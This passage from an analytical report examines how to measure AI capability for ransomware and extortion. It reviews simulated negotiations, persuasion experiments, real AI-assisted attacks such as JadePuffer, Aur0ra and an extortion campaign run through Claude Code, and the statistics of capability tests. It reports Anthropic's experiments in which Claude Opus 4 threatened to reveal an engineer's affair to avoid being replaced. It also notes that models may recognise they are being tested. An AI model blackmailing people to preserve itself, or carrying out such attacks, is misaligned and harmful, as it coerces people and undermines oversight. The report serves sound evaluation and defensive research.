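The victim's finances also affect the outcome. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), which describes academic study of the subject as "relatively underexplored", and *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) both treat the negotiation as a game in which the victim's losses grow over time. In the 2021 model, the victim has limited capital and cannot do business while its data is encrypted, so holding out for a lower ransom may cost more than quickly paying a higher one. The model is deliberately simplified, but it shows why a payment is weak evidence of the extortionist's skill. A company that is days from bankruptcy might pay even if the ransom note is badly written.

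### Negotiations between models

A tester could have one language model play the extortionist and another play the victim. The model playing the victim might receive a description of an invented company, including its cash, its daily losses and the state of its backups. The tester would then record whether the two agreed on a ransom and, if so, how much. The test would harm nobody, and the tester could repeat it thousands of times.

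The tester also designs the victim. A victim model told to save the company at any cost will probably pay more often than one told never to fund criminals. The extortionist's score would then depend heavily on the tester's instructions to the victim.

Existing studies of threats against language models were designed to answer other questions. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a model acting for a user. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. The researchers wanted the model to respond the same way if the rival threatened to burn the $100 instead, which would not harm the user. Because the threats were fixed in advance and the model could only give in or refuse, the experiment can show whether a model treats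 two threats alike, but not how well an AI extortionist would bargain.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models as the source of threats. It defines persuasion as changing what the target believes or prefers, and coercion as threatening and imposing costs. In three settings, one model decided whether to approve another's proposal. Telling the proposer to use coercion raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. All three figures include the effect of extra attempts, because runs with these instructions continued after a refusal and the comparison runs did not.

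In a separate negotiation over a meeting time, the threatening model gained little overall from coercion because more talks ended without a deal. These results are a reason not to use persuasion skill as a measure of extortion skill. But the threatened models risked only failing a task, whereas a ransomware victim may lose a business.

Testers could make simulated victims more realistic by basing them on real negotiations. *Inside LockBit* (2025) analyses a leaked database from the LockBit ransomware group that contains 208 negotiation chats. In many of them, the victim never took part. If a simulated victim always replies, testers might overestimate how often an AI system would get the chance to negotiate.

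The closest work on hostage-style negotiation also differs from extortion. In *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people who negotiate in conflict zones and tried out ChatGPT-based planning tools on two real cases. The tools helped people prepare for negotiations but did not conduct them or make threats.

### Chatbots used by ransomware groups

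Criminals have started to use AI in negotiations, but public reports contain little information about how well it works. In June 2025, a new group called GLOBAL GROUP advertised an AI chatbot in the panel its customers use to communicate with victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* reports that the security company Picus Security examined the group's malware and infrastructure and found very few new features. Quorum Cyber, another security company, thought the chatbot would be significant "if operational as advertised". The group no longer exists, according to ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups*. The advertisement shows that someone thought criminals would want such a tool, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot ever persuaded a victim to pay.

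The security company Gambit Security uncovered an attack on an Israeli company in which hackers stole about half a million files and asked an AI agent how much the victim could afford. The agent estimated $500,000 and helped draft the demand. The company's representative replied that attacks of this kind typically cost between $60,000 and $80,000. The agent took this as a sign that the company would negotiate, and advised the hackers to present the payment as "insurance" against a leak. Israel National News' *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company* doesn't report the outcome, so we can't tell whether this was good advice. The hackers passed the company's reply to the agent themselves, so the agent was more an adviser than an independent extortionist.

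ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla* describes another criminal, a partner of the ransomware group The Gentlemen, who had an AI system use the stolen data to write a "pressure report" about each victim and estimate what ransom the victim might accept. A tester could safely imitate this task with an invented company's accounts, but the right estimate would be hard to determine because nobody would be deciding whether to pay.

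AI can also make extortion more profitable without making the threats more convincing. Lawfare reports that a falling share of victims pay to prevent a leak, and that the INC/Lynx group uses AI to hack more often to make up for it. Another group, FulcrumSec, is trying instead to gain more leverage over each victim. A test of negotiating skill would be relevant to FulcrumSec's approach but would not measure how AI helps INC/Lynx.

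### Persuading volunteers

The best evidence on how AI affects people's decisions comes from experiments with consenting participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team, mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford, first published the work in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey. Participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

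In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI systems shifted opinions more than every group of human persuaders did, beating ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6.

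Much of this advantage seems to come from replying faster and at greater length. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human speed and length, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The fourth experiment is the closest to extortion, because it involved money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity, or, in the control group, to an AI system about something unrelated:

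| Conversation partner | Increase in average donation over the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been under 2 pence or over 11. The finding that AI raised more money is much more certain. The gap was 14.7 pence, with a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any influence from either kind of conversation.

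### Why a donor differs from a victim

The donation experiment is good evidence that AI can get people to give small sums to a cause they may already like, but extortion differs in several ways.

A fundraiser tries to make giving attractive, while an extortionist needs something to threaten the victim with if they refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 could not have punished anyone for keeping the £1. If it had held the only copy of a company's customer records, the quality of its arguments might have mattered far less.

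Extortion also requires a different kind of trust, because the victim has to believe that a criminal will keep a promise after being paid, not that a well-known charity will use a donation well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could rarely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But a company can ask for evidence, as Tarraf did when he made Qilin prove that it could decrypt the files. An AI system that cannot restore the data will fail that check however well it writes.

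The setting also differs from corporate extortion. The median donation conversation lasted ten minutes, and each participant decided alone. A company may have weeks to decide, with help from lawyers, an insurer and a professional negotiator. An AI system's ability to produce many claims in a few minutes is probably less useful against a group that can spend a day checking them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the stakes were low and that experienced negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested.

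The donation result cannot settle whether AI would be good or bad at extortion. Fear and time pressure could make a victim easier to influence than a relaxed volunteer.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which its models used threats. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes a description of one from the company's report on Claude 4. The researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair. Anthropic later tested 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own.

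These experiments measure propensity. They show that a model with access to private messages may, under particular conditions, choose blackmail without being asked.

These tests are much weaker evidence that a model can carry out extortion. The researchers had already put the damaging secret in the emails, so the model did not have to break into anything or search half a million files for something useful. The engineer was invented, so he could not defy the threat, tell his wife himself or report the message to a colleague. A threat counts as blackmail whether or not it would have worked. Unusually for extortion, the threat was meant to keep the model in service rather than to collect money, so the model needed no payment address or way to launder the proceeds.

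### What a study with volunteers could measure

An ethical experiment could get closer to extortion than the donation study did. Suppose that 400 volunteers each play the finance director of an invented company. They know that the attack is simulated, but they receive a budget and may keep whatever they do not spend, so paying the ransom costs them real money. Half have working backups and half do not. Within each half, some negotiate with an AI extortionist and some with a human one. The results might look like this:

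| Situation | Paid the human extortionist | Paid the AI extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| Working backups | 10% | 14% |
| No backups | 50% | 54% |

In this invented example, losing the backups raises the payment rate by 40 percentage points, while replacing the human with AI raises it by four. With only 100 people in each group, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. Reporting that "54% of victims without backups paid the AI" would be accurate but misleading, because most of those who paid would have paid a person too.

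Such a study could also measure whether people understood the demand, believed the threat and asked for proof, and how much they offered. Professional negotiators could take part, to test whether an AI system that succeeds against novices can also succeed against someone like Tarraf.

A test that threatens volunteers with the loss of a £20 bonus could not measure how often real victims would pay. The volunteers do not face redundancies, a lawsuit or patients whose treatment has stopped, and they can leave at any time. Researchers could make the threat more frightening by not telling people it was an experiment, but they would then be extorting them, which is the harm the test was supposed to avoid.

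## What AI did in real ransomware attacks

In real ransomware attacks, victims lose data and sometimes pay ransoms, which experiments with volunteers cannot reproduce. But nobody designed these attacks as tests, so investigators have to work out from the surviving traces which steps a model carried out and which a person did.

*3AM Hits European Schools*, a report by Baciu for the security company Bitdefender, distinguishes three ways AI can take part in an attack. In an "AI-generated" attack, a model writes the malware. In an "AI-assisted" attack, people build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an "AI-operated" attack, the AI chooses the commands, reads the results and adjusts, as a human attacker would. AI-operated attacks are the closest to what capability tests try to measure. PromptLock would have been one if anyone had used it against a victim.

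### The Claude Code extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

The criminal gave Claude Code standing instructions with preferred methods and priorities for choosing targets. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped break into networks, collected passwords and extracted data. According to Anthropic, it made decisions such as which data to take. It analysed victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote notes that appeared when their machines started. For each victim, it drew up a plan comparing ways to make money, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data or blackmailing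 people named in it.

Claude did not encrypt any data, so the criminal needed no decryption key. A victim who paid would have received only a promise to delete the stolen data, and deletion is almost impossible to verify. The demands ranged from 75,000 to 500,000 US dollars in Bitcoin, although the summary of Anthropic's report says that some exceeded 500,000. Each note gave a deadline and a contact address for that victim, so the criminal could have collected a payment, but Anthropic does not report that anyone paid.

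Anthropic runs Claude, so it could presumably examine the criminal's sessions directly. That makes it a good source on what the model did but a weaker one on what happened to the victims, which may be why it says "potentially" about the 17 organisations. Anthropic wrote the ransom note and the other documents in the report as simulations, so outsiders cannot check the quality of Claude's financial analysis.

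OODAloop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". The report is more measured, calling Claude both a consultant and an operator and describing a person who set the goals and supplied many of the methods.

### JadePuffer

In July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig announced what it considers the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on two machines. The first was exposed to the internet and ran Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. The AI agent entered it through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and explored the network. The real target was the second machine, a production database server.

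On the database server, the agent encrypted 1,342 records containing the settings of the victim's online services, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note. It also deleted whole databases, some of which, judging by their names, held customer data.

The damage was serious, but the extortion was badly flawed because the agent's program generated a random key, displayed it once, and never saved or sent it. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. That may be slightly too strong, because the agent evidently read what its other programs displayed, so a log on the attacker's side might still contain the key. But nothing suggests that the attacker planned to retrieve it, and no key could restore the deleted databases. JadePuffer's first attack was therefore closer to a wiper with a ransom note than to ransomware, at least in terms of whether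 the victim could recover the data.

The attacker could still have restored the databases from a copy. A comment in the agent's code mentions an existing backup on another server, but Clark found no evidence that the agent had copied anything there, and the server's address appears nowhere else in the attack. The ransom note also inaccurately described customer data and personal information as encrypted, whereas the code that Sysdig captured encrypted only the settings.

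Clark cannot tell whether the attacker or a stranger would have received the ransom. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and its owner moves every deposit on immediately, so someone would have collected the payment. If the Bitcoin address was a mistake, the attacker could have corrected it by email, since the note also gave an email address.

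#### A probable decoy and a missing password

Several details suggest that the Langflow machine was a *decoy*, a deliberately vulnerable computer that researchers set up to watch attackers, though Clark never says so. He mentions that a file the agent took ended up in a "jail", where Sysdig logged it as a captured item, and that the agent responded to "planted" text. The attacker also returned to the same machine after Sysdig published its report, and a real owner would probably have fixed it by then.

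If the machine was a decoy, the passwords and files on it were probably worthless. The machine would also have given the agent a route to someone else's server, the same weakness that exposed outsiders during AISI's tests.

Clark describes the database server as a real production machine. His account of the damage there comes from the programs that Sysdig captured as they passed through the Langflow machine, and he does not describe an inspection of the server itself. The figure of 1,342 appears in the agent's revised ransom note. The damage probably happened as he describes, but the evidence is less direct than a damage report from the victim.

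The agent logged in to the database server with the password for its most powerful account. Sysdig did not see the agent find the password and does not know where it came from. If a person supplied it, the agent skipped one of the hardest parts of the attack, and the password would count as a leg-up under TIBER's rules.

A person probably chose the victim too. Sysdig's second report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), says the first attack made clear that "a human can point an agent at an environment" and have it conduct extortion. "From start to finish" therefore means from the moment someone gave the agent a target. Neither report describes the agent's instructions, because Sysdig could not see them.

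#### The second attack

Later in July, the attacker returned with a purpose-built encryption program instead of the improvised code. The program targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models and the data used to train them. Clark attributes both attacks to the same operator because the ransom notes contain the same email address.

The new program fixes the most serious flaw in the first attack. It stores the decryption key in a form that only the attacker can unlock, so the attacker should be able to restore the files after payment. Clark infers this from the program's design and does not report a successful decryption. He also does not establish whether a person or a model wrote the program.

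The agent's contribution is clearer in how it got the program running. When a download failed, it wrote a series of scripts, each fixing a fault in the previous one, and within six minutes it had a way to run the program on the underlying machine. Its last script included a count of encrypted files, but Clark does not report the result. If the machine was a decoy, the count would be a poor measure of harm anyway.

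Clark found no sign of data theft in the second attack, so the attacker's only leverage was the encryption. He argues that AI models are valuable ransom targets because rebuilding one costs between 75,000 and 500,000 dollars, and writes that an organisation "can't simply restore" one. But he also recommends offline copies, and a company with a recent copy would lose only the work it had done since making it.

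The security company ZeroFox considered the output of autonomous agents unreliable and likely to result in broken extortion demands. JadePuffer's first attack fits that description well, but its second fits less well, because a criminal can give an agent a reliable encryption program so that the agent only has to work out how to deliver it.

### Aur0ra

The people behind the Aur0ra ransomware, also spelled Aurora, did more of the work themselves. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* reports on an investigation that the security company Sophos published in November 2026. People broke into the networks and deployed the ransomware, while AI agents did much of the work in between.

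The attackers gave the agents login details, targets and objectives. The agents mapped each network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved between machines with little supervision. In some organisations, they gained administrator control over every account and computer in the central directory. Three of those organisations later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. One attacker also told an agent to find the victim's backup servers, a task that few capability tests include.

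Sophos had good evidence for this division of labour because it recovered records from Cursor, the AI coding assistant the attackers used, including some of the instructions they had typed. The attackers ran models from several companies through Cursor, at first almost exclusively Anthropic's.

The agents were unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* describes a Gambit Security study of attacks on ten victims between 8 April and 26 May 2026. Most of the agent's commands failed at first. Some worked after several corrections, but others never did, and the attacker got only a report of what the agent had tried. A test that scores only the final result would miss many of these failures. A real attacker may not mind them unless one alerts the victim.

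CloudSEK (2026), another security company, studied the exposed files of one of Aur0ra's partners and found that he had compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries between April and July. CloudSEK emphasises human work more than Sophos does. It describes an experienced attacker with his own tools who used Cursor to plan attacks, mainly in the final weeks. This is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account, in which the agent was already active in April.

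Help Net Security notes that Gambit and CloudSEK apparently studied the same exposed files, so their reports do not independently confirm each other. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had helped, or whether every break-in led to data theft and an extortion attempt, according to its story *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*, published by Ynetnews.

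Aur0ra's attacks earned money. CloudSEK found a key in the ransomware and used it to read a finished negotiation, which had ended in a settlement. CloudSEK and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, then identified two confirmed payments by victims and two more that probably came from other victims. All four had passed through the same laundering network. But CloudSEK does not name the victim in the negotiation or show that an AI agent had worked in the networks of those who paid, so the payments are not evidence that the attacks succeeded because of AI.

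### 3AM

Between 10 and 19 September 2026, a partner of the 3AM ransomware group attacked a group of schools in the United Kingdom. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacker reached 50 machines, encrypted 37 of them and stole 40 finance-related files. On the first recorded day, the attacker took passwords from the schools' backup system.

The most elaborate step came on the last day, when the attacker spent about three hours linking three separately managed networks so that accounts from one could log in to the others. One wrong setting can make the link fail. Baciu thinks such work suits a model, which can read an error message and try again, though he calls this an interpretation, not a finding.

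Investigators found this damage on real machines, so it is better established than JadePuffer's. The attacker also had what double extortion requires. 3AM's encryption software had been in use since 2023, so the attacker probably had a working way to restore the files. Infosecurity Magazine does not report a payment, and Bitdefender never found out how the attacker got in.

Bitdefender concludes that a person set the goals and a model did much of the mechanical work. Unlike Sophos, it had no record of what the attacker told the model. It inferred this division of work largely from timing.

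### Inferring a model from its behaviour

The best timing evidence comes from commands that failed. On 13 September, the attacker ran a command against one of the schools' machines and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a version with one small change 49 seconds after that, then a complete rewrite using a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need much longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine retries, Baciu found delays of 40 to 101 seconds, however large the change. Before the retries began that day, commands arrived two to 16 minutes apart, as if someone was reading the output and deciding what to do next.

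Nine retries are a small sample, and a person who had prepared several versions in advance could have produced the same timing. But other clues also suggest that the attacker used a model. A command for the backup software contained details that contradicted the software's manual, a mistake typical of a model writing from memory, and the attacker's scripts came in numbered revisions.

Baciu could not examine the attacker's computer, so he cannot identify the model or rule out that a person was copying its commands into the schools' network and pasting the results back. If so, the model still wrote the commands, but the person could have read each one before running it.

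For JadePuffer, Clark offers four kinds of evidence, which vary in strength:

- After a failed login, the agent took 31 seconds to submit a working correction that dealt with the specific cause of the failure. It made similar corrections throughout an attack that involved more than 600 separate programs.
- The code was full of comments explaining the purpose of each step, which people rarely write in code they will use once. But a person could have asked a model to write the code beforehand, so the comments do not show that a model was running the attack.
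- The agent acted on ordinary written text that it found on the target, and did so again in sessions weeks apart. A fixed script could not have done this. It could be the strongest evidence of the four, but Clark does not reveal the text or the agent's response, so nobody else can assess it.
- The payment address may have come from a model's training data. Clark admits that he cannot tell whether it did, so it adds little.

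The speed and variety of the corrections make it very likely that a model was working in real time. They are much weaker evidence that no person was involved, because someone could have supervised the agent or stepped in between tasks without leaving any trace Sysdig could see.

### The division of labour

The cases differ most in who broke in and who did the damage:

| Part of the attack | Claude Code campaign | JadePuffer, first attack | Aur0ra | 3AM |
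|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | A person, using scan results | Probably a person | People | Probably a person |
| Breaking in | Claude and a person | A model, with one password of unknown origin | People | Unknown |
| Moving through the network | Claude, under a person's direction | A model | Mostly models | Probably a person and a model |
| Doing the damage | Claude stole data | A model encrypted and deleted data | People deployed the ransomware | Unknown |
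| Writing the demand | Claude | A model | Fixed note inside the ransomware | Not reported |
| Payments | None reported | None reported | Two confirmed, two probable | None reported |

The only attackers known to have received money are the ones who broke in and deployed the ransomware themselves. CloudSEK could read one of Aur0ra's negotiations and trace its payments, but nobody had similar access to the other attackers' finances, and some victims of the Claude Code campaign may have paid quietly. The known payments therefore don't show that human control made the attacks profitable.

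The table also shows that Claude had taken part in nearly every stage of an extortion campaign a year before JadePuffer, which Sysdig claimed was a "first". JadePuffer was new in that a model encrypted a victim's data, and did so with no sign of a person intervening.

### Claims by criminals

In November 2026, a little-known group called n0n said on its leak site that it had stolen data from two major credit card companies and a large bank. It gave them 48 hours to respond and then published some of the data. National Law Review reports that n0n attacks with independent AI agents and has recorded 365 victims in three months.

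That would be about four victims a day, far more than the 20 or so that CloudSEK attributes to Aur0ra's partner over four months. But the article gives no independent evidence for the number or for the role of the agents. The bank denies that anyone attacked it and blames a software bug for an outage that week. One of the card companies has confirmed that no payment card data was compromised, which leaves open whether there was a break-in. The published files are some evidence that n0n stole data from someone, but they do not show how.

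An extortionist has good reason to exaggerate. A company that believes it faces hundreds of machines running nonstop may be more willing to pay, and other criminals may want to join a group that appears to be succeeding. National Law Review nevertheless treats the claims as established and advises companies to consider deploying "offensive AI agents" of their own. The claims come from a leak site and are unconfirmed, so they are a poor basis for that decision.

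### What victims and security companies report

For a 2026 report, the security company Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. Among the ransomware victims, 84% said the attackers had used AI (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*).

This figure is a share of victims, although the headline presents it as a share of attacks. Of those victims, 69% had suffered more than one successful attack in a year. If ten companies each suffered three attacks, and eight of them believed that AI had played a part in one of the three, 80% of the victims would report AI, but it would have featured in only eight of the 30 attacks, or 27%. Similarly, the survey's finding that 59% had paid a ransom at least once does not give the share of attacks that ended in payment.

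More fundamentally, victims usually cannot know whether or how an attacker used AI. Bitdefender examined the traces of the 3AM attack in detail and still could not say which model the attacker had used or how. An IT manager who receives an unusually fluent phishing email may reasonably suspect AI, but that suspicion is much weaker evidence than the instructions Sophos recovered. "Used AI" could also mean anything from polishing a ransom note to running the whole attack.

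Case counts suggest that investigators often suspect malicious use of AI where there was none. Sophos reviewed a year of casework, up to the end of June 2026, in which staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI. It confirmed malicious use of AI in 34 of them, or about 40%. The count is not limited to ransomware, and it could be too low, since a careful attacker's use of AI might leave no evidence. Even the criminals' own messages may not show what AI did. In Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD*, a profile of the ransomware group The Gentlemen, leaked chats suggest that the group's partners used AI models, particularly DeepSeek, but don't show exactly how.

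Most of these sources also have a commercial interest in their claims. Sysdig, Sophos, Bitdefender and Semperis all sell protection against the attacks they describe, and claiming a "first" attracts attention. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches people who misuse its model. Their technical findings shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, especially where they publish timestamps and admit what they could not see, as Clark and Baciu both do. Their forecasts and broader claims about who can now run ransomware deserve more caution. Clark, for example, concludes that the skill needed has fallen to the cost of running an agent. Yet his main case is an attack on a neglected server, using a password that somebody may have supplied, and it left the attacker with little to offer the victim in return for a ransom.

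Sophos (2026) concludes more modestly that AI's most immediate effect on cybercrime is to make attacks faster, not to create new kinds. Attackers still have to get in, move around and take data out. Defenders can still observe these steps but have less time to react. The 3AM and Aur0ra cases fit this conclusion well, since the attackers in both used familiar techniques and the models mainly took over the repetitive work of trying a command, reading the error and trying again.

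## From a completed proxy to real capacity

Testers can check their proxies against real attacks. JadePuffer's first attack would have passed any test that only measures whether files changed, but it failed as ransomware because the attacker probably could not have restored the data. Whether a completed proxy demonstrates real capacity depends on which capacity the tester has in mind and how much of the attack the test supplied.

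### The same operation on a worthless file

The best argument for trusting these tests is that the proxy and a real attack use the same operations. An encryption program reads a file, transforms its contents and writes them back, regardless of the file's value. Encrypting 20,000 files instead of 20 takes more access and time, but hardly any more skill.

Real attacks support this argument to some extent. Language models encrypted planted files in the NYU experiment, and less than a year later JadePuffer's agent apparently encrypted records on a working company server. It would therefore have been a mistake to dismiss the experiment because its files were worthless.

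The argument is strongest for wipers. An AI system that thoroughly overwrites a disposable machine has done nearly everything a saboteur would want to do to that machine. A saboteur would still need to gain access to a machine that matters and to its backups.

### The work around the operation

The best argument against inferring real capacity from a completed proxy is that encryption is the part of a ransomware attack criminals need the least help with, since they can rent the software. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts that take people the most time: choosing victims, moving through the network, gaining higher privileges, finding the backups, deploying the ransomware and negotiating. The team, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, considers the encryption itself easy to automate and sees little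 scope for language models to help with it.

A test can also supply the part that would go wrong in a real attack. The researchers' code handled the encryption key in the NYU experiment, whereas in JadePuffer's first attack the agent's program handled the key and never saved it. Raz and colleagues had listed correct encryption as an assumption of their study, although only one of the smaller model's eight successful encryption runs was correct.

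The criminals in Aur0ra deployed the ransomware themselves, which seems to support the same objection but shows only what they chose to delegate. The agents might have managed the deployment well. An attacker who already has reliable ransomware gains little by asking an agent to write more, and may want to decide personally when to strike.

A system can get full marks on an encryption proxy even if it adds nothing to what criminals already have, while one that would be extremely useful to a group like Aur0ra could fail.

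### Why a score may be too high

Testers often start the AI system inside the network or tell it where to look. Few studies measure how much this help raises the success rate, but Liu and colleagues did so by repeating the same tasks with different amounts of information. One part of their benchmark contains 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of them when it knew only the address of each application, and 33.0% when it had more concrete hints, such as which pages were vulnerable and to what kind of attack. A tester who published only the second figure would have made the system look about twice as capable of breaking in without help.

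Scores are also higher when there are no defenders, because noise has no consequences for the attacker. Aur0ra's operators evidently worried about noise. Help Net Security reports that one of them told an agent to switch to quieter methods, and that Sophos has high confidence the group used AI to check whether its tools would get past security software. A test without defenders doesn't measure this kind of care, so a clumsy attacker can score as well as a discreet one.

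Generous scoring is the easiest of these problems to fix. A tester who accepted a success message from the model can still check the files. Correcting for a supplied password or an absent defender is harder, because the tester cannot tell from the finished run whether the model would have succeeded without the password or with a defender present.

### Why a score may be too low

Refusals, a poor scaffold or a small budget can all hide a model's ability. The larger NYU model, for example, refused to read files that the smaller one read easily. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 security puzzles, allowing 30 commands for each, and it solved 11. Many of its failures involved simple mistakes, such as a wrongly typed option, or repeated small variations on an approach that did not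 work. Thirty commands leave little room to recover from such mistakes. A real attacker can let an agent run for days, and the models AISI tested were still improving after 100 million tokens.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which could raise or lower its score, as AISI warned about its simulated internet. The tester can't know which without comparing runs where the signs of a test are more obvious with runs where they are less obvious.

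There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Suppose a test provides a password, which makes the task easier, and stops after an hour, which makes it harder. A 40% success rate could then overstate or understate real capacity. The tester would learn more by repeating the test without the password, and then with a longer limit, changing one thing at a time.

A verified success shows that the system can do the task with the help it was given, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task in this set-up. A better scaffold might later get it to succeed.

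### Ten successes in ten runs

In the NYU experiment, the larger model destroyed the chosen files in all of its runs on the industrial controller, apparently ten out of ten. This doesn't establish a 100% success rate, because a somewhat unreliable system can also succeed ten times in a row.

If a system succeeds in all ten of ten runs, the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 69% to 100%. The lower end is the rate at which ten successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of ten successes is p^10, and setting that equal to 0.025 gives p = 0.025^(1/10), or about 0.69. The upper end is 100% because a system that always succeeds would also produce this result.

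By the same calculation, a system that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%. A tester would need 72 successes in 72 runs to raise the lower end of the interval to 95%.

For many criminals, the difference between 69% and 100% hardly matters. A group that attacks hundreds of companies a year can tolerate failing at three in ten. The difference matters much more to an attacker with one target and one chance.

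The interval also covers only chance variation between repeats of the same test. The NYU runs used different sets of files but the same machine with the same setup. Another thousand runs would narrow the interval without showing whether the model could destroy files on a different company's controller.

### Five steps at 90% each

Testers who have measured each step of an attack separately may want to combine the results. If an AI system succeeds at each of five steps 90% of the time, its chance of completing all five seems to be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

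This is correct only if each 90% is a *conditional* rate, meaning how often the system succeeds at a step when it starts from its own results in the earlier steps. Separate tests don't measure that, because the tester normally gives the system a clean starting point for each step.

For example, suppose the fourth step is to find a company's backups and the fifth is to delete them. In the test of the fifth step, the tester supplies a complete list of backups, and the system deletes them all in 90% of runs. In a real attack, it would have to use its own list, which might be good enough to pass the fourth test but still leave out a server. If it succeeds at each of the first four steps 90% of the time but then at the fifth only 60% of the time, its chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 39%.

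The true figure can also be higher than 59%. Suppose the system attacks 100 networks and each step, when attempted from the system's own earlier results, would work on 90 of them. The system completes the attack on 90 networks if every step fails on the same ten well-defended ones, but on only 50 if each step fails on a different ten. Multiplying the rates assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, which is unlikely when the same company has set up all the defences.

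Multiplying success rates also assumes that each failure is final. JadePuffer's agent repeatedly failed, diagnosed the problem and tried again. A system that can recover in this way may complete more attacks than its first-attempt success rates suggest. Running the whole chain in a cyber range avoids most of these problems, which is a good reason to use one despite the cost.

### Measuring what an attack costs

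Even a perfect estimate of the success rate doesn't show how much the AI system changes what criminals can do. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on the attacker's costs, and argue that the main danger of AI is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap enough for more people to carry it out.

To build their framework, they first selected seven typical kinds of attack from records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then identified each attack's *bottlenecks*, the stages that take at least 10% of the total effort, and chose tests for the skills those stages require. Finally, they want to combine the results into a score for how much a model reduces the resources an attacker needs, based on measures such as time saved and success rate.

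To check the bottlenecks, they asked ten security experts at Google to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The experts estimated days of work, which the researchers converted into money at a salary of 500,000 US dollars a year. These are the average results:

| Stage of the attack | Share of total effort | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious file) | 35.9% | 9 |
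| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they probably cover all 13 attacks. On these figures, the last stage, actions on objectives, is far from trivial, but much of the result comes from one espionage campaign, SolarWinds. Without SolarWinds, that stage took 11% of the effort, and its average cost fell from $525,000 to $16,500.

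The survey provides little evidence about ransomware in particular. Only three of the 13 attacks were ransomware or wipers: WannaCry, NotPetya and the attack on Ireland's health service. The researchers picked the 13 for their exceptional impact, so typical criminal attacks may have quite different costs. The framework includes the last stage, but its examples for that stage all involve getting data out of the network, not holding it for ransom or wiping it.

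A more basic objection is that the experts estimated the cost of repeating the attacks with Google's staff, while criminals can buy parts of an attack from each other. An encryption program that takes an expert ten days to write would cost about 20,000 dollars at the salary in the study, assuming 250 working days a year. But the NCSC found a criminal selling the source code of a known strain for as little as 2,000 dollars, so an AI system that writes the program for nothing would save the criminal only that much.

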